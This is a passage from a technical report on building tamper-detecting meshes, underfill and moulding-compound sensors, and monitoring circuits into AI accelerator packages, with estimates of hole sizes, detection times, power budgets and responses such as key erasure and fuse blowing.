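Misalignment matters most where two parts cover each other's gaps. If two staggered layers with 100 µm traces and gaps are misaligned by 50 µm, the smallest reliably detectable hole grows from 200 to 250 µm. Placing a lid to within a few tens of micrometres is much harder than aligning two layers in one factory process. Both layers of a staggered mesh should therefore be in the same part, and meshes in different parts should overlap by at least a few tenths of a millimetre.

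The order of assembly can also cause failures. If a manufacturer solders the lid's mesh contacts before soldering the package to a circuit board, the second step may remelt the contacts unless their alloy has a higher melting point. A joint can open slightly at that temperature and close again as it cools, so a test at room temperature may miss the fault. Measuring the mesh after lid attachment, after board soldering and at both ends of the operating temperature range would show which step caused a break.

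A seam designed to break makes rework harder. An engineer who finds a void between a die and an ordinary lid can sometimes remove the lid, clean the surfaces and fit another. With IBM-style traces on the substrate, removing the lid ruins part of the substrate, to which the expensive dies and memory are attached. The manufacturer could reduce this loss by putting the fragile traces on the lid or ring and only sturdy contact pads on the substrate. The broken traces would come off with the discarded part, and its replacement would have new ones.

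An attacker could exploit the same arrangement by fitting a new lid after a break-in. To prevent this, the device would have to recognise its own lid, for example by the resistances or capacitances of the lid's traces, and accept a replacement only through an authorised procedure, which an attacker could also target. A safer rule would allow lid replacement only at the factory, before the device receives its keys and arms its monitor, and treat any later removal as tampering.

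A technician can change the cold plate on a lidded package without disturbing the seam, so routine service shouldn't require opening the package. On a package without a lid, the old thermal material lies directly on the backs of the dies, and scraping it off could cut the mesh. A hard protective layer over the traces would help, but it would add to the insulation, and the heat budget allows only a few micrometres of that.

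## Using the underfill and moulding compound as a sensor

Moulding compound is a filled epoxy, stiffer than underfill, that typically surrounds the dies. An attacker coming from the side has to cross the moulding compound, the underfill, or both, so a designer might hope to use these materials to detect the intrusion. Neither epoxy can form a pattern of traces by itself, but a manufacturer can put conductors on the surfaces either one touches or, with moulding compound, set them in place before the epoxy flows around them.

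### How underfill gets into the gap

An accelerator's dies are flip-chip parts, which means that they sit face down on solder joints. The manufacturer solders them first and adds the underfill afterwards. A machine lays a line of liquid epoxy along one or two edges of the warmed part, and capillary action draws the liquid in between the joints. For two flat surfaces a distance h apart, the time to travel a length L is

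t = 3ηL²/(hγ cos θ)

η is the liquid's viscosity, γ its surface tension and θ the angle at which it meets the surfaces. With typical values for warm underfill (0.2 Pa·s, 0.03 N/m and a cosine of 0.9), crossing a 53 mm interposer through a 60 µm gap takes about 17 minutes, and drag from the joints adds to that. An oven at around 150 °C then hardens the epoxy over an hour or two.

Liquid underfill flows several centimetres around thousands of joints, so any conductors suspended in it would end up in random places. Once it hardens, no tool can reach into the gap to draw a pattern. A continuous conductor in the underfill would also short the joints together. Some manufacturers instead place an insulating film on the die before soldering and press the joints through it. This film could in principle carry printed traces, but the joints would have to pierce the film without cutting the traces.

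### Traces on either side of the gap

The simplest alternative is to run one trace around the rim of the interposer's underside and another on the substrate directly below. The geometry is the same as for the adhesive seam under the stiffener ring. If both traces stand out from their surfaces into a 60 µm gap, a horizontal hole 60 µm high must sever at least one of them. This height is far below the 200 µm target for the sides.

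These traces would detect a drill, and they would probably tear if someone pried the interposer off. A thin blade or a solvent that leaves the traces intact could still get through, as at the adhesive seam. The size of hole they would detect follows from their geometry. That they would tear is conjecture, because it depends on the underfill holding the traces more firmly than the layers beneath do.

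### Chains of spare solder joints

Solder joints span the gap, so a blade can't slip between the two surfaces without cutting joints. Packaging engineers already wire spare joints into chains on test packages and monitor their resistance to detect cracks. A tamper sensor could use the same circuit, with a row of spare joints around the interposer's edge, linked by short traces that alternate above and below the joints.

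Joints 70 µm wide at a spacing of 110 µm leave gaps of 40 µm. By the single-layer formula, one row detects a horizontal hole of 180 µm, and two staggered rows detect one of 125 µm. A row around the example interposer needs about 1,900 joints. As a related precaution, Buer and Kaufmann suggest placing sensitive signals on solder balls at least two rows in from the edge of the package.

The chain would detect a broken joint much better than a damaged one. With copper links as thick as the substrate's traces, the whole chain has a resistance of roughly 16 Ω. Cutting halfway through a joint adds at most about 2 mΩ, as much as warming the chain by 0.03 °C.

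False alarms are the main worry. Joints far from the centre of a package undergo the most strain as it heats and cools, so spare joints at the edge would be among the first to crack, and the monitor could not easily distinguish this wear from an attack. Spare joints scattered among the working ones would suffer less strain, but they would detect a vertical drill only if it hit one. The idea is usable only if an edge chain lasts long enough under an accelerator's daily temperature swings, and how long it would last is unknown.

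### Measuring the capacitance of the filled gap

Two facing electrodes with underfill between them form a capacitor:

C = ε₀εA/h

Here ε is the epoxy's relative permittivity, about 3.5, and A is the electrode area. Electrodes of 1 mm² across a 60 µm gap have a capacitance of about 0.52 pF. If an attacker dissolves all the epoxy between them, the capacitance falls by about 71%. These electrodes are the only sensor in the gap that responds directly to the loss of the underfill, even when every conductor is intact.

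A small hole is much harder to detect, because a 100 µm hole through the epoxy lowers the reading by only about 0.6%. Moisture could easily hide that change. Water has a permittivity of about 80, so absorbing half a percent of its volume in water would raise the epoxy's permittivity by about 1.3%. Comparing neighbouring electrodes would cancel only part of this drift, because moisture enters from the edges and spreads unevenly. An attacker could also refill the hole with similar epoxy, so the monitor has to be running during the attack.

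Space is also limited. A 1 mm² electrode replaces about 80 joints, so electrodes that size can only go at the rim. Published work on capacitive covers and coatings shows that such measurements are possible in general, but whether they would work in the gap under an accelerator, with thousands of amperes flowing through nearby joints, is still conjecture.

### Random particles that identify the chip

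A coating can work without any pattern if the chip measures the coating's randomness. Tuyls, Schrijen and colleagues (2006), in *Read-Proof Hardware from Protective Coatings*, sprayed chips with a hard phosphate containing particles of titanium dioxide and titanium nitride. The particles vary in size, shape and position, so the capacitance differs from place to place. Comb-shaped sensors in the chip's top metal layer measured this capacitance, and the chip derived a key from the readings whenever it needed one. The titanium nitride also made the coating opaque.

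Each chip had 31 sensors, each 120 × 120 µm. One served as a reference and the other 30 gave three bits each, for a total of 90. Across 36 chips, the readings varied about 19 times as much between chips as between repeated measurements of one chip. Repeated readings of the same chip differed in fewer than four bits, few enough for an error-correcting code to fix.

The researchers then used a focused ion beam to cut two holes, each 100 × 100 µm and about 1.5 µm deep, in a coating 6 µm thick. Fourteen of the 90 bits changed, too many for the code to correct. Several sensors responded because the beam implanted ions in the surrounding coating. A mechanical drill would not implant ions, so it might pass between sensors with less effect.

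Damage did not hide the key completely. Tuyls and colleagues estimated that an attacker who captured the damaged reading would have to search about 2⁵¹ candidates for a 128-bit key. That was a substantial obstacle in 2006, but a machine testing a billion candidates per second could now search them all in 26 days, and many machines could share the work.

On an accelerator, the coated side would face the interposer, so an attacker who removed the lid would reach the uncoated back. Tuyls and colleagues left open how to protect the back. Immler and colleagues add that such coatings do not address attacks while the chip is running. This matters for an accelerator that may run for months between restarts, although repeating the measurement during operation would help. Covering an 800 mm² die would take about 56,000 sensors of the same size, while a 2 × 2 mm guarantee processor would need about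 280.

The underfill might carry the particles instead. Ordinary underfill already contains silica particles, but silica's permittivity is close to that of epoxy, so their positions would hardly affect the reading. Titanium dioxide would give much more contrast. *Information-theoretic analysis of coating PUFs* (Skoric, Maubach and colleagues, 2006) models a coating between two parallel plates, which resembles a filled gap. In this model, the available randomness grows as √n (log n)^(3/2), where n is the number of particles that fit across the gap, so going from 12 to 24 particles would roughly double it. This supports using small particles, but the model leaves out solder joints, moisture and electrical noise.

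### A cage of bond wires

Moulding compound gives a designer more freedom because the manufacturer can put conductors in place before the compound flows in. Broadcom's patented cage, described by Buer and Kaufmann, uses bond wires, the fine wires that connect the pads of a face-up die to its substrate. The die has two staggered rows of pads along its edge. Wires from the outer row carry sensitive signals, and protective wires from the inner row arch over them and land farther out on the substrate, so a probe coming from the side or at an angle meets the protective wires first.

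Metal on the die and substrate joins the protective wires into a zigzag circuit. A version with two circuits of opposite polarity detects shorts between neighbouring wires as well as breaks in a wire. The protective pads are separate from the chip's normal power supply, so the circuit can stay active when the rest of the chip is off.

In the patent's example, the pads are 30 µm wide and the wires about 23 µm thick. Each signal wire lies between two protective wires whose centres are 60 µm apart, so the gap between the protective wires is 60 − 23 = 37 µm. By the single-layer formula, a hole 83 µm wide must sever a protective wire, and this size is well within the target for the sides. These figures are based on design dimensions, not on the results of an attack.

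The cage suits wire-bonded chips because their signals leave through exposed loops at the edge of the die. A flip-chip accelerator has no such loops. A manufacturer could still stand wires around the dies, but they would protect only the sides and take up space needed for the memory stacks. Moulding compound can also bend fine wires as it flows, and at a spacing of 37 µm a small displacement could cause a short.

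### A mesh that breaks with its encapsulant

IBM's *Tamper-responding encapsulated enclosure having flexible protective mesh structure* (Farquhar, Feger and colleagues, 2005) is a patent on a flexible film with conductive ink lines on one side and metal lines on the other. The two sets of lines interleave when seen from above. The ink lines are 250 µm wide, or as narrow as 50 µm. The manufacturer wraps the finished film around a circuit card, places it in a steel container and encapsulates it in epoxy that becomes brittle as it hardens.

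As in IBM's later seam designs, the lines stick more strongly to the epoxy than to the film, so cracking or peeling the epoxy should break them. The layout also places lines that are far apart along the circuit next to each other, so a short between neighbours bypasses much of the resistance and is easy to detect.

This enclosure surrounds a whole card, and its film would trap far too much heat above a compute die. A strip of similar film could instead lie in the moulding compound near the edge of a package. The brittle epoxy is harder to use in a package, because an encapsulant that cracks easily could damage the parts it surrounds. Farquhar and colleagues also allow a flexible coating if removing it is at least as likely to damage the mesh, and that seems the better choice for a package.

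### Meshes on moulded parts

The work closest to a sensing accelerator package came from UNSETH, a European research project. Candaele's *Electronic Packaging and Interconnect Tool Box for Secured Smart Systems Packaging* describes a system-in-package, which combines several dies in one package. The manufacturer casts the dies into moulding compound to form an artificial wafer, then builds thin layers of wiring, called redistribution layers, on its surface. One variant had a mesh in these layers with a thin-film shield. X-ray images show a mesh on the face opposite the solder balls.

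Candaele reports 10 µm traces and gaps only for a separate high-density variant and gives no dimensions for the mesh. The prototypes were still in functional and reliability testing. The project's technology roadmap also lists underfill on packages with solder balls, with no explanation of how it would provide protection.

The project's second approach was a plastic cap with a resistive mesh printed inside it. The printer sprays a focused mist of silver ink, so it can print on a three-dimensional surface and change the layout for every unit. *Tamper Respondent Envelope Solutions Realized by Additive Manufacturing* (Roscher, Saeidi and colleagues, 2017) describes a mesh in which two silver layers about 1.5 µm thick alternate with about 2 µm of parylene, an insulating polymer. Laser-cut vias connect the silver layers, and the mesh has four independent loops of about 3 m each.

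With traces of 150 µm and gaps of 250 µm, one layer detects holes of 550 µm. Two evenly staggered layers would detect 350 µm, slightly worse than the best commercial enclosures. The cap did well in reliability tests:

| Test of the printed cap | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 500 cycles between −55 and 125 °C | No failures |
| 1,000 hours at 125 °C | Resistance within 5%, no cracks or peeling |
| More than 20,000 twists at 7° | Passed |
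| X-ray scan of the whole 164 × 110 mm cap | Resolution too coarse to show the mesh |
| X-ray scan of a 14 × 10 mm area at about 7 µm | Traces visible, arrangement of layers unclear |

About 130 small scans would cover the cap, so the X-ray results are less reassuring than they look. The project also had a laboratory assess the security of its prototypes, but that evaluation was still under way when Roscher and colleagues reported. The project ended in June 2017, according to Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Unique Smart anti-tampering and Enveloping TecHnologies*, and no results of the evaluation appear to be public.

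Heat rules out using the process unchanged on an accelerator. Roscher and colleagues give parylene's peak temperature as 200 °C, but soldering a package to its board takes about 240 °C. Even if the layers survived, 4 µm of parylene above Rubin's compute dies would make the dies nearly 70 K hotter at full power. The process could still print a mesh on the stiffener ring or the outer moulding compound after soldering.

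Later German research went further in combining the levels of protection. *Challenges and novel approaches for the development of hardware-related trustworthy electronics*, by Middendorf, Böttcher and colleagues, describes VE-SAFE, a project to design meshes and intrusion sensors jointly for the chip, package and module. The project was at an early conceptual stage in 2021.

### Sensing a missing layer with light

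An optical sensor could detect someone grinding the package away. Hasan and ElKabbash (2026), in *Goos-Hänchen-Shift Photonic Sensor for Nanometer-Scale Delayering and Tamper Detection in Semiconductor Packages*, propose a small laser inside the package that reflects a beam off a thin film. The beam travels through the film before reflecting at its outer surface, so it comes back displaced sideways by an amount that depends on the film's thickness:

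D = D₀ + St

In the simulation, the slope S is 5.3, so removing 1 nm of film moves the beam by 5.3 nm. A detector that can locate the beam to within 150 nm would detect the loss of about 28 nm of film. Narrow drill holes have to go deeper than wide ones before the sensor responds. The reading stayed nearly constant when the simulated laser's wavelength drifted by 10 nm or its angle by 1° in either direction.

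Hasan and ElKabbash argue that a mesh protects only the area it occupies, while their sensor could examine extended areas of the package. But each beam senses only the spot where it reflects, so they propose splitting the laser into several beams to cover more. Their simulation has air above the film, whereas in an accelerator thermal material and metal cover the dies, so the sensor seems better suited to exposed surfaces near the rim. The sensor has not been built, so its false-alarm rate can't yet be judged.

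### Would the additions weaken the underfill?

The underfill mainly keeps the solder joints from tearing. When heated, an organic substrate expands about as much as its copper and far more than silicon. If a silicon interposer 53 mm on a side could expand freely, warming by 60 °C would shift its corners about 32 µm relative to the substrate, more than half the height of the gap between them. The underfill bonds the two surfaces together, so the package bends slightly and the joints deform much less.

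Spare joints should do the least harm, since they are the same as the working ones. Traces are riskier because epoxy may bond differently to copper than to the surrounding surface, and peeling tends to start at such boundaries. Traces 15 µm thick on both surfaces would also halve a 60 µm gap where they face each other, which slows the epoxy's flow there and makes air voids more likely. A void beside a joint leaves the joint without support. Keeping the traces at the rim, outside the outermost working joints, limits the damage, although peeling can spread inwards.

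Adding particles would affect the underfill's flow more than its thermal expansion. Underfill makers add silica because plain epoxy expands much more than solder. Replacing some of that silica, equal to 5% of the underfill's volume, with titanium dioxide would raise the expansion by only about 0.4 parts per million per degree. Adding the same amount of titanium dioxide without removing silica would be worse, because it would thicken the underfill. If the filler rises from 45% to 50% of the volume, the Krieger–Dougherty formula for dense suspensions gives a viscosity about 60% higher, which would lengthen the 17-minute flow to about 28 minutes. Titanium nitride also conducts, so a cluster of particles could short two joints only 40 µm apart.

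These estimates favour spare joints and rim traces over new particles, but they can't predict fatigue. A manufacturer would have to put packages with and without the sensors through the same temperature cycles, then use ultrasound to look for peeling and cross-sections to look for cracked joints.

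## Monitoring the mesh and responding to a break

The monitor has to detect a break and respond before the attacker reaches anything useful. The time available depends on the attacker's tool. If 1.5 mm separates an outer substrate mesh from the dies, a drill advancing at 1 mm/s takes 1.5 seconds to cross it, but a punch moving at 10 m/s takes only 150 µs. Few sensing methods are both fast enough to catch the punch and precise enough to detect a careful repair, so a good monitor probably combines a fast method with a precise one.

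### Resistance

The simplest monitor passes a small current through each trace and measures the voltage. A cut makes the resistance almost infinite, and a short lowers it. Thales' *Mesh Sensor* is a ready-made circuit of this kind that a chip designer can add to a die. It has 16 inputs, each with a high and a low alarm threshold. According to Thales, in a 65 nm process it occupies less than 0.1 mm², draws less than 4 µA and detects a change in under 100 µs. The inputs take turns, so if the 100 µs applies to one input, checking all 16 could take 1.6 ms.

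Seven of these circuits would cover the 100 segments of the example substrate mesh, using less than 28 µA and 0.7 mm² of silicon. The method's main advantage is its low current, which a small battery can supply for months or years.

The main weakness of monitoring a mesh by its resistance is that many different circuits have the same resistance. An attacker can swap in a matching resistor or touch a trace with a probe that draws almost no current, and the reading hardly changes.

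### Signals an attacker can't predict

A monitor can also send a changing signal through the mesh and check that the same signal comes out. Vasile and Svasta (2020), in *Security System for Detecting Tampering and Thermal Side Channel Attacks*, describe monitors that randomly vary the timing or shape of pulses so that an attacker can't cut out part of the mesh and feed in a recorded signal. They add that these active circuits respond faster than steady-current circuits, which are prone to noise or delay when the traces have high resistance.

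A common random source is a linear-feedback shift register, a chain of memory cells that feeds a combination of its own bits back to its input. But anyone who records 64 consecutive bits from a 32-cell register can calculate all the later ones. An encryption circuit avoids this problem but takes more circuitry.

If the monitor sends random bits, an attacker who can only guess them is wrong half the time, so the chance of getting 20 bits right is about one in a million. Sending 20 bits takes 20 µs at one million bits per second. Each segment of the example mesh has a capacitance of roughly 120 pF, so driving all 100 segments at this rate and 1 V would take about 3 mW.

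A wire soldered across a loop still carries the real signal, so every bit arrives correctly. The bits arrive early if the wire is much shorter than the trace it replaces, but bypassing 10 cm of trace makes them at most 0.6 ns early, which a simple digital receiver would not detect.

Vasile and Svasta's own monitor measures how the mesh responds to different frequencies. The outer layer of the mesh is made of closed loops that are not connected to the monitor. A trace in the next layer follows the same path and carries the test signal, so cutting or shorting a loop changes the trace's output. The monitor steps through 32 frequencies from 50 to 205 MHz. It changes frequency every 250 ms, so a full sweep takes 8 seconds, although each measurement needs only about 20 ms.

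This whole mesh needs only two connections, which is attractive in a crowded package. But the two layers coincide, so the outer one doesn't cover the gaps in the inner one. The traces and gaps are each 200 µm wide, which makes the detectable hole diameter 600 µm.

### Capacitance

The monitor that Immler and colleagues built can detect changes that leave every trace intact. Its circuit drives the electrodes in one layer of a 16 × 16 matrix and measures the signal at those in the other. Each driven electrode forms a capacitor of about 50 picofarads with each receiving one, and every crossing between them contributes about 27 femtofarads (fF, thousandths of a picofarad). Random differences in the width and roughness of the traces make neighbouring capacitors differ by up to about 132 fF.

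To measure such a small difference directly, the circuit drives two neighbouring electrodes with equal sine waves of opposite sign, at 33.3 kHz. A receiving electrode that crosses both picks up two currents that nearly cancel. The remaining current has the size

I = 2πfV·ΔC

where f is the frequency, V the voltage and ΔC the difference between the two capacitances. At 1 V, a difference of 10 fF gives about 2 nA. An amplifier turns this current into a voltage, and a microcontroller records eight cycles and extracts the 33.3 kHz component.

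The noise in one measurement is about 1.7 fF, so the loss of a single 27 fF crossing should be clearly visible. The 16 driven electrodes form eight pairs, and the circuit measures each pair at 16 receiving electrodes, which gives 128 capacitance differences. A full scan takes about 38 ms, and the circuit uses 0.6 W. Immler and colleagues estimate that a chip measuring all 16 receiving electrodes at once could finish in under 5 ms.

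Damage that affected both electrodes of a pair equally could still cancel out, so the circuit has a second mode that drives one electrode at a time and measures its full capacitance. This mode raises an alarm if a capacitor differs from the average by more than 15%. A third test uses a simple comparator to check each electrode for breaks and shorts, which is much faster than a capacitance scan. While the device runs, the monitor alternates between the tests. It also compares each pair's capacitance difference with its value at start-up and with the previous reading, so it can detect gradual and sudden changes.

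A substrate mesh would give much weaker signals. Two 20 µm traces that cross with 30 µm of insulation between them have a capacitance of only about 0.4 fF, or perhaps 1 fF with the field around the edges. The example mesh has about four times as many crossings as the cover, but each electrode pair would still total only about 3 to 8 pF. If the crossings varied by the same percentage as in the cover, neighbouring capacitors would differ by roughly 1 to 2 fF, about as much as the noise. Narrow traces may vary more, and a purpose-built chip would have less noise, but a designer should still measure real substrates before relying on their capacitances for a key.

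### From capacitances to a key

In the cover, the variation is large enough. At the factory, the device measures the 128 differences and derives a key from them, uses the key to encrypt its sensitive data, and discards it. At each start it derives the key again:

1. It measures every difference ten times and averages the results. This takes 384 ms and lowers the noise to about 0.5 fF.
2. It subtracts the average of each group of 16 values that share a driven pair, which removes most of the effects of temperature and of the regular layout.
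3. It sorts each value into one of 40 equally wide intervals. Each interval stands for a symbol.
4. An error-correcting code repairs the few symbols that have changed since the factory measurement.
5. The corrected symbols yield the key, which decrypts the data.

A value near the edge of an interval could easily cross into the next one. To prevent this, the factory stores each value's distance from the centre of its interval, and the device subtracts that distance every time it starts, so an unchanged value lands in the centre. The stored distances don't directly reveal the correct interval.

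Immler and colleagues choose the width of the intervals from the noise σ and the largest remaining temperature drift D:

Q = 2yσ + 2D

With y = 3.29, noise alone moves a value out of its interval about once in 1,000 readings. For σ = 0.5 fF and D = 1.7 fF, Q is about 6.7 fF. Wider intervals would make the key more reliable but yield fewer bits and let more damage go unnoticed.

At this width, each value contributes about 3.5 bits of min-entropy, a measure of how hard a value is to guess when the attacker tries the most likely one first. The 128 values give about 440 bits in total. The usable total is smaller because neighbouring values are slightly related and the error-correcting data reveal some information about them. A 128-bit key looks achievable, but the exact margin is uncertain because Immler and colleagues left their final error-correction scheme for a later publication.

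### Timing echoes

Time-domain reflectometry (TDR) sends a fast pulse down a trace and records the echoes. Part of the pulse reflects wherever the trace breaks, branches or comes close to other metal, so the pattern of echoes serves as a fingerprint of the whole trace. *Active Time-Domain Reflectometry for Unattended Safeguards Systems* (2016), from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, examines the same method for detecting tampering with the long cables of the International Atomic Energy Agency's unattended monitoring equipment.

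Laboratory reflectometers are expensive, but Götte and Scheuermann built one for a mesh from less than €10 of parts. Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) explains how. A microcontroller with a high-resolution timer produces the pulses and measures the echoes. An HDMI redriver, a chip that normally restores video signals weakened by a long cable, sharpens the pulses' edges. The microcontroller's converters are much too slow to record a whole echo from a single pulse, so the circuit repeats the pulse and samples the echo at a slightly different moment each time.

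The prototype distinguishes events less than 200 ps apart, 25 times better than the earlier work that Götte and Scheuermann compare it with. In a package, signals travel at about 1.6 × 10⁸ m/s, roughly half the speed of light. The pulse has to go to the fault and back, so 200 ps corresponds to

x = vt/2 = (1.6 × 10⁸ m/s × 200 ps)/2 = 16 mm

along the trace. That is still a precise location, because the trace is folded. In a 7 × 7 mm segment, 16 mm of trace amounts to little more than two passes across the segment, side by side, in a strip about 0.1 mm wide.

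A change much smaller than 16 mm produces a weaker echo. For a small added capacitance C on a trace of impedance Z, the reflected share of a pulse with rise time t is roughly CZ/(2t). At 50 Ω and 200 ps, adding 1 pF reflects about 12% of the pulse. An ordinary oscilloscope probe adds several picofarads, so its reflection is easy to detect. The finest probes that Immler and colleagues considered add slightly more than 20 fF and would reflect only about 0.25%, which could be hard to distinguish from the effect of a temperature change.

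A long trace makes the pulse fade. For a moderately resistive trace, the share that returns from the far end is about

e^(−R/Z)

where R is the resistance of the trace. The undivided 98 m copper mesh has a resistance of 5.6 kΩ, so at 50 Ω practically nothing would come back. Dividing it into 100 segments lowers R to 56 Ω, and about a third of the pulse returns. The fastest parts of the pulse suffer more because they flow only in the outer 1.6 µm of the copper, where they meet about three times the resistance. Only about 3% of them return, which blurs echoes from the far end. Shorter segments would help, at the price of more connections.

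Dividing a mesh made of highly resistive film would not make it workable, because with 20 µm traces at 25 Ω per square, the fast part of a pulse would die out within about a millimetre. This is another reason to prefer copper for a first design.

Götte and Scheuermann have released their circuit diagrams, software and raw data, with measurements from about 120 test specimens. The publisher's reviewers rated the material functional. The specimens were ordinary circuit boards, so a package mesh would still need its own tests. The prototype is also far too large for a package. *A High-Performance, Reconfigurable, Fully Integrated Time-Domain Reflectometry Architecture Using Digital I/Os* (2021) describes a reflectometer on a chip, the form a package would need.

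The table compares the four methods. The connection counts are for 100 separate segments, except the capacitance count, which is for a 16 × 16 matrix. The TDR estimates assume 1,000 pulses per measured point, at a million pulses per second.

| Method | Detects | Can miss | Connections | Power | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Breaks, shorts, large bridges | Matching resistors, light probing | 200 | Under 28 µA, from Thales's figures | Under 100 µs to 1.6 ms |
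| Random digital patterns | Breaks, shorts, replayed signals | Bridges that carry the real signal | 200 | About 3 mW (estimate) | About 20 µs (estimate) |
| Capacitance | Breaks, shorts, lost crossings, damaged shield | Very small repairs | 64 | 0.6 W | 38 ms per scan |
| TDR | Breaks, bridges, most probes | The finest probes, damage on very resistive traces | 100 | Probably a few tenths of a watt | About 6 s for all segments (estimate) |

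Combining random patterns with one of the two precise methods would cover most of these gaps. The patterns can run continuously on the same traces, with short pauses for capacitance or TDR measurements. TDR looks better suited to a copper substrate mesh, because its signal doesn't shrink with the area of each crossing. Capacitance is more attractive for the lid or stiffener ring, where traces are wider and insulation can be thinner.

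### Where the monitor should sit

Putting the monitor on the circuit board would require the fewest changes to the package, but it would let an attacker bypass the mesh. If both ends of each segment leave the package through solder balls, an attacker can measure the segment's 56 Ω from outside, connect a 56 Ω resistor to the monitor in its place, and drill through the real segment undetected. Random patterns would pass through the resistor too. Imitating a capacitance matrix or an echo pattern takes more work, but the attacker can do it with ordinary tools on an open board.

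The wires that carry the alarm have the same weakness. If the monitor is inside the package but its alarm reaches the key memory through a solder ball, the attacker only has to hold that ball at the "no alarm" voltage. The mesh, the monitor, the key memory, the disabling circuit and all the wires between them must therefore be inside the protected volume.

That leaves the compute die and a separate security chiplet. A monitor on the compute die would have the shortest path to the circuits that the response has to stop. But the die's designers would have to fit sensitive analogue measurement circuits onto a hot, electrically noisy die and reserve connections for them that could otherwise carry power or data. The monitor would also have to keep working while the rest of the die is off, and the company would have to repeat much of this work for every new generation.

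A chiplet can use an older process, such as the 65 nm one for which Thales gives its figures, and the same design can serve several accelerators. But its messages to the compute die cross the interposer, and *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024) shows that a laser can read signals on such connections between chiplets. In Semiconductor Engineering's *New Approaches To Limit Cyberattacks On Hardware*, Scott Best of the chip-design company Rambus argues that stacking dies directly on one another makes the connections much harder to reach.

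The compute die should therefore respond when an expected signal stops, rather than wait for an alarm. In the design of Immler and colleagues, the monitor continuously sends the host a heartbeat, which is a pulsed signal whose frequency varies at random, and a separate steady signal. If either stops, the host erases its data, so cutting the wires triggers the response instead of preventing it. An attacker with a laser could still read the heartbeat and try to imitate it. In a stronger version, the compute die would send the chiplet a new random number several times a second and stop running unless the chiplet returned it, correctly signed with a secret key.

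A chiplet with this kind of check seems the better choice for a first product, as long as it sits under the finest part of the mesh. Logic on the die is not safe by itself. In *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port*, AMD acknowledges an attack that reads secrets from its older programmable chips through the back of the silicon. AMD treats this attack as outside the protection those chips offer and suggests tamper-responsive enclosures to customers at higher risk.

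### Sensors spread through a stack of dies

A manufacturer could also make the sensing layer from working circuits. *Tamper sensor for 3-dimensional die stacking* (Lebuff, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a patent application from the chip maker Xilinx, describes a top die with small memory banks spread over nearly its whole surface. Each bank contains shift registers, chains of one-bit memory cells that pass data along at each clock tick. A lower die sends test data up through vertical conductors in the silicon and through the banks, then checks what comes back.

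The lower die can address the banks individually, so thousands of sensors can share a few wires. Banks in the same row or column form a chain, and one version can read the array in opposite directions. If a hole breaks a chain, reading it from both ends should locate the damage. The threat described in the application is laser and focused-ion-beam attacks through the back of the stack.

The array's spacing determines how small a hole it can detect. If the array registers only damage to a bank, and the banks are points on a square grid with spacing p, the largest hole that fits between them has a diameter of p√2. Detecting every 100 µm hole would require a spacing of 70 µm, or about 160,000 banks on an 800 mm² die, which is a small number for a modern chip. The wires between banks add some protection, but a laser that only reads signals through the silicon may leave the test data unchanged.

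On an accelerator, the extra die would lie between the compute die and the lid, so the joint beneath it would have to conduct heat well. The sensor also stops working when it loses power. An earlier Xilinx patent, *System and method for secure deconstruction sensor in a heterogeneous integration circuitry* (Gupta, Wesselkamper and colleagues, 2024), may help with that because it links a sensor that detects dismantling to the secure start-up of a multi-die device.

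### What should happen after a break

Erasing the keys is the fastest response. Overwriting a 256-bit key in on-chip registers takes well under a microsecond, but the device also has to erase any copies of it. In the monitors that Vasile and Svasta describe, the detection circuit erases the stored secrets itself and sends the processor an interrupt that software can't block. The processor then clears its working memory and registers before stopping.

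Erasing the signing key protects against forged reports, because the accelerator needs the key to sign valid reports about its use. It also gives an inspector evidence of tampering, since the accelerator can no longer prove its identity. It doesn't stop the accelerator from computing if the owner can load other firmware.

Loss of a PUF key serves the same aims while the power is off, and no circuit has to act because the damage itself destroys the key. Once the device has started, the key or the data it unlocked are in ordinary memory, so an active monitor has to erase them. An attacker could also repair the mesh, and the PUF key survives if the repair restores enough of the original capacitances. Immler and colleagues mention that owners could enrol an ageing cover again in the field. For an accelerator under an agreement, this would let the owner drill a hole and then register the damaged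 mesh as the new reference, so only the inspectors should be able to authorise re-enrolment.

To stop an accelerator from computing after a break-in, the response has to disable the hardware permanently. It can stop the clock at once and then blow fuses without which the compute dies or memory controllers cannot start. Fuses spread over many circuits are better than one central fuse, which an attacker could bridge with a focused ion beam. Permanent disablement is the only response that works for an agreement that must hold even when the owner no longer minds being discovered.

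Permanently disabling the chip also makes mistakes very expensive and gives saboteurs an easy way to destroy someone else's accelerators. A graded response would limit the damage. The chip could pause after a single odd reading, erase its keys after a confirmed change, and blow its fuses only after both a severed trace and a failed second test. But every extra step gives the attacker more time, so the chip must not compute or release data while the monitor is checking.

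### Power loss, heat and false alarms

A monitor can't detect anything without power, and some methods would drain a battery much faster than others. A 220 mAh coin cell could run one 4 µA Thales circuit for about six years, or the seven that the example substrate needs for about eleven months. The capacitance monitor draws 175 mA at 3.3 V, which would use up the same charge in 75 minutes, so it works without a battery and checks the cover at the next start. An attacker might also cut the power during operation to prevent erasure, so the package needs a small internal reserve. Running the full capacitance monitor for 10 ms would take a capacitor of about 3 mF, which is too large for a crowded package. Blowing 64 fuses at 0.2 µJ each would take only about 7 µF. The best use of the reserve is to erase the keys as soon as the supply fails, whatever the cause, and to restore them at the next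 start only if the mesh passes its checks.

Heat changes every reading, and an accelerator heats up faster and less evenly than an HSM. Immler and colleagues tested three covers between −20 and +60 °C. After correction, the differences in a representative group of capacitances drifted by less than 1.7 fF, about a quarter of the width of an interval. Vasile and Svasta tested their meshes from −20 to +80 °C. At about 80% of the frequencies, the monitor could distinguish all the tested cuts and shorts from the effects of temperature, and they discard the rest. Götte and Scheuermann's monitor also picks up temperature changes, according to Hackaday. Immler and colleagues' correction assumes that all 16 capacitors in a group warm up together, which may not be true when one compute die is busy and the other idle. An accelerator would need temperature sensors near the mesh and reference readings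 taken at several workloads. Long-term drift looks more manageable. After repeated cycles of drying at 110 °C and damp heat at 90 °C, most of the cover's values returned to within 0.4 fF of the original, although some in its unsupported flaps did not.

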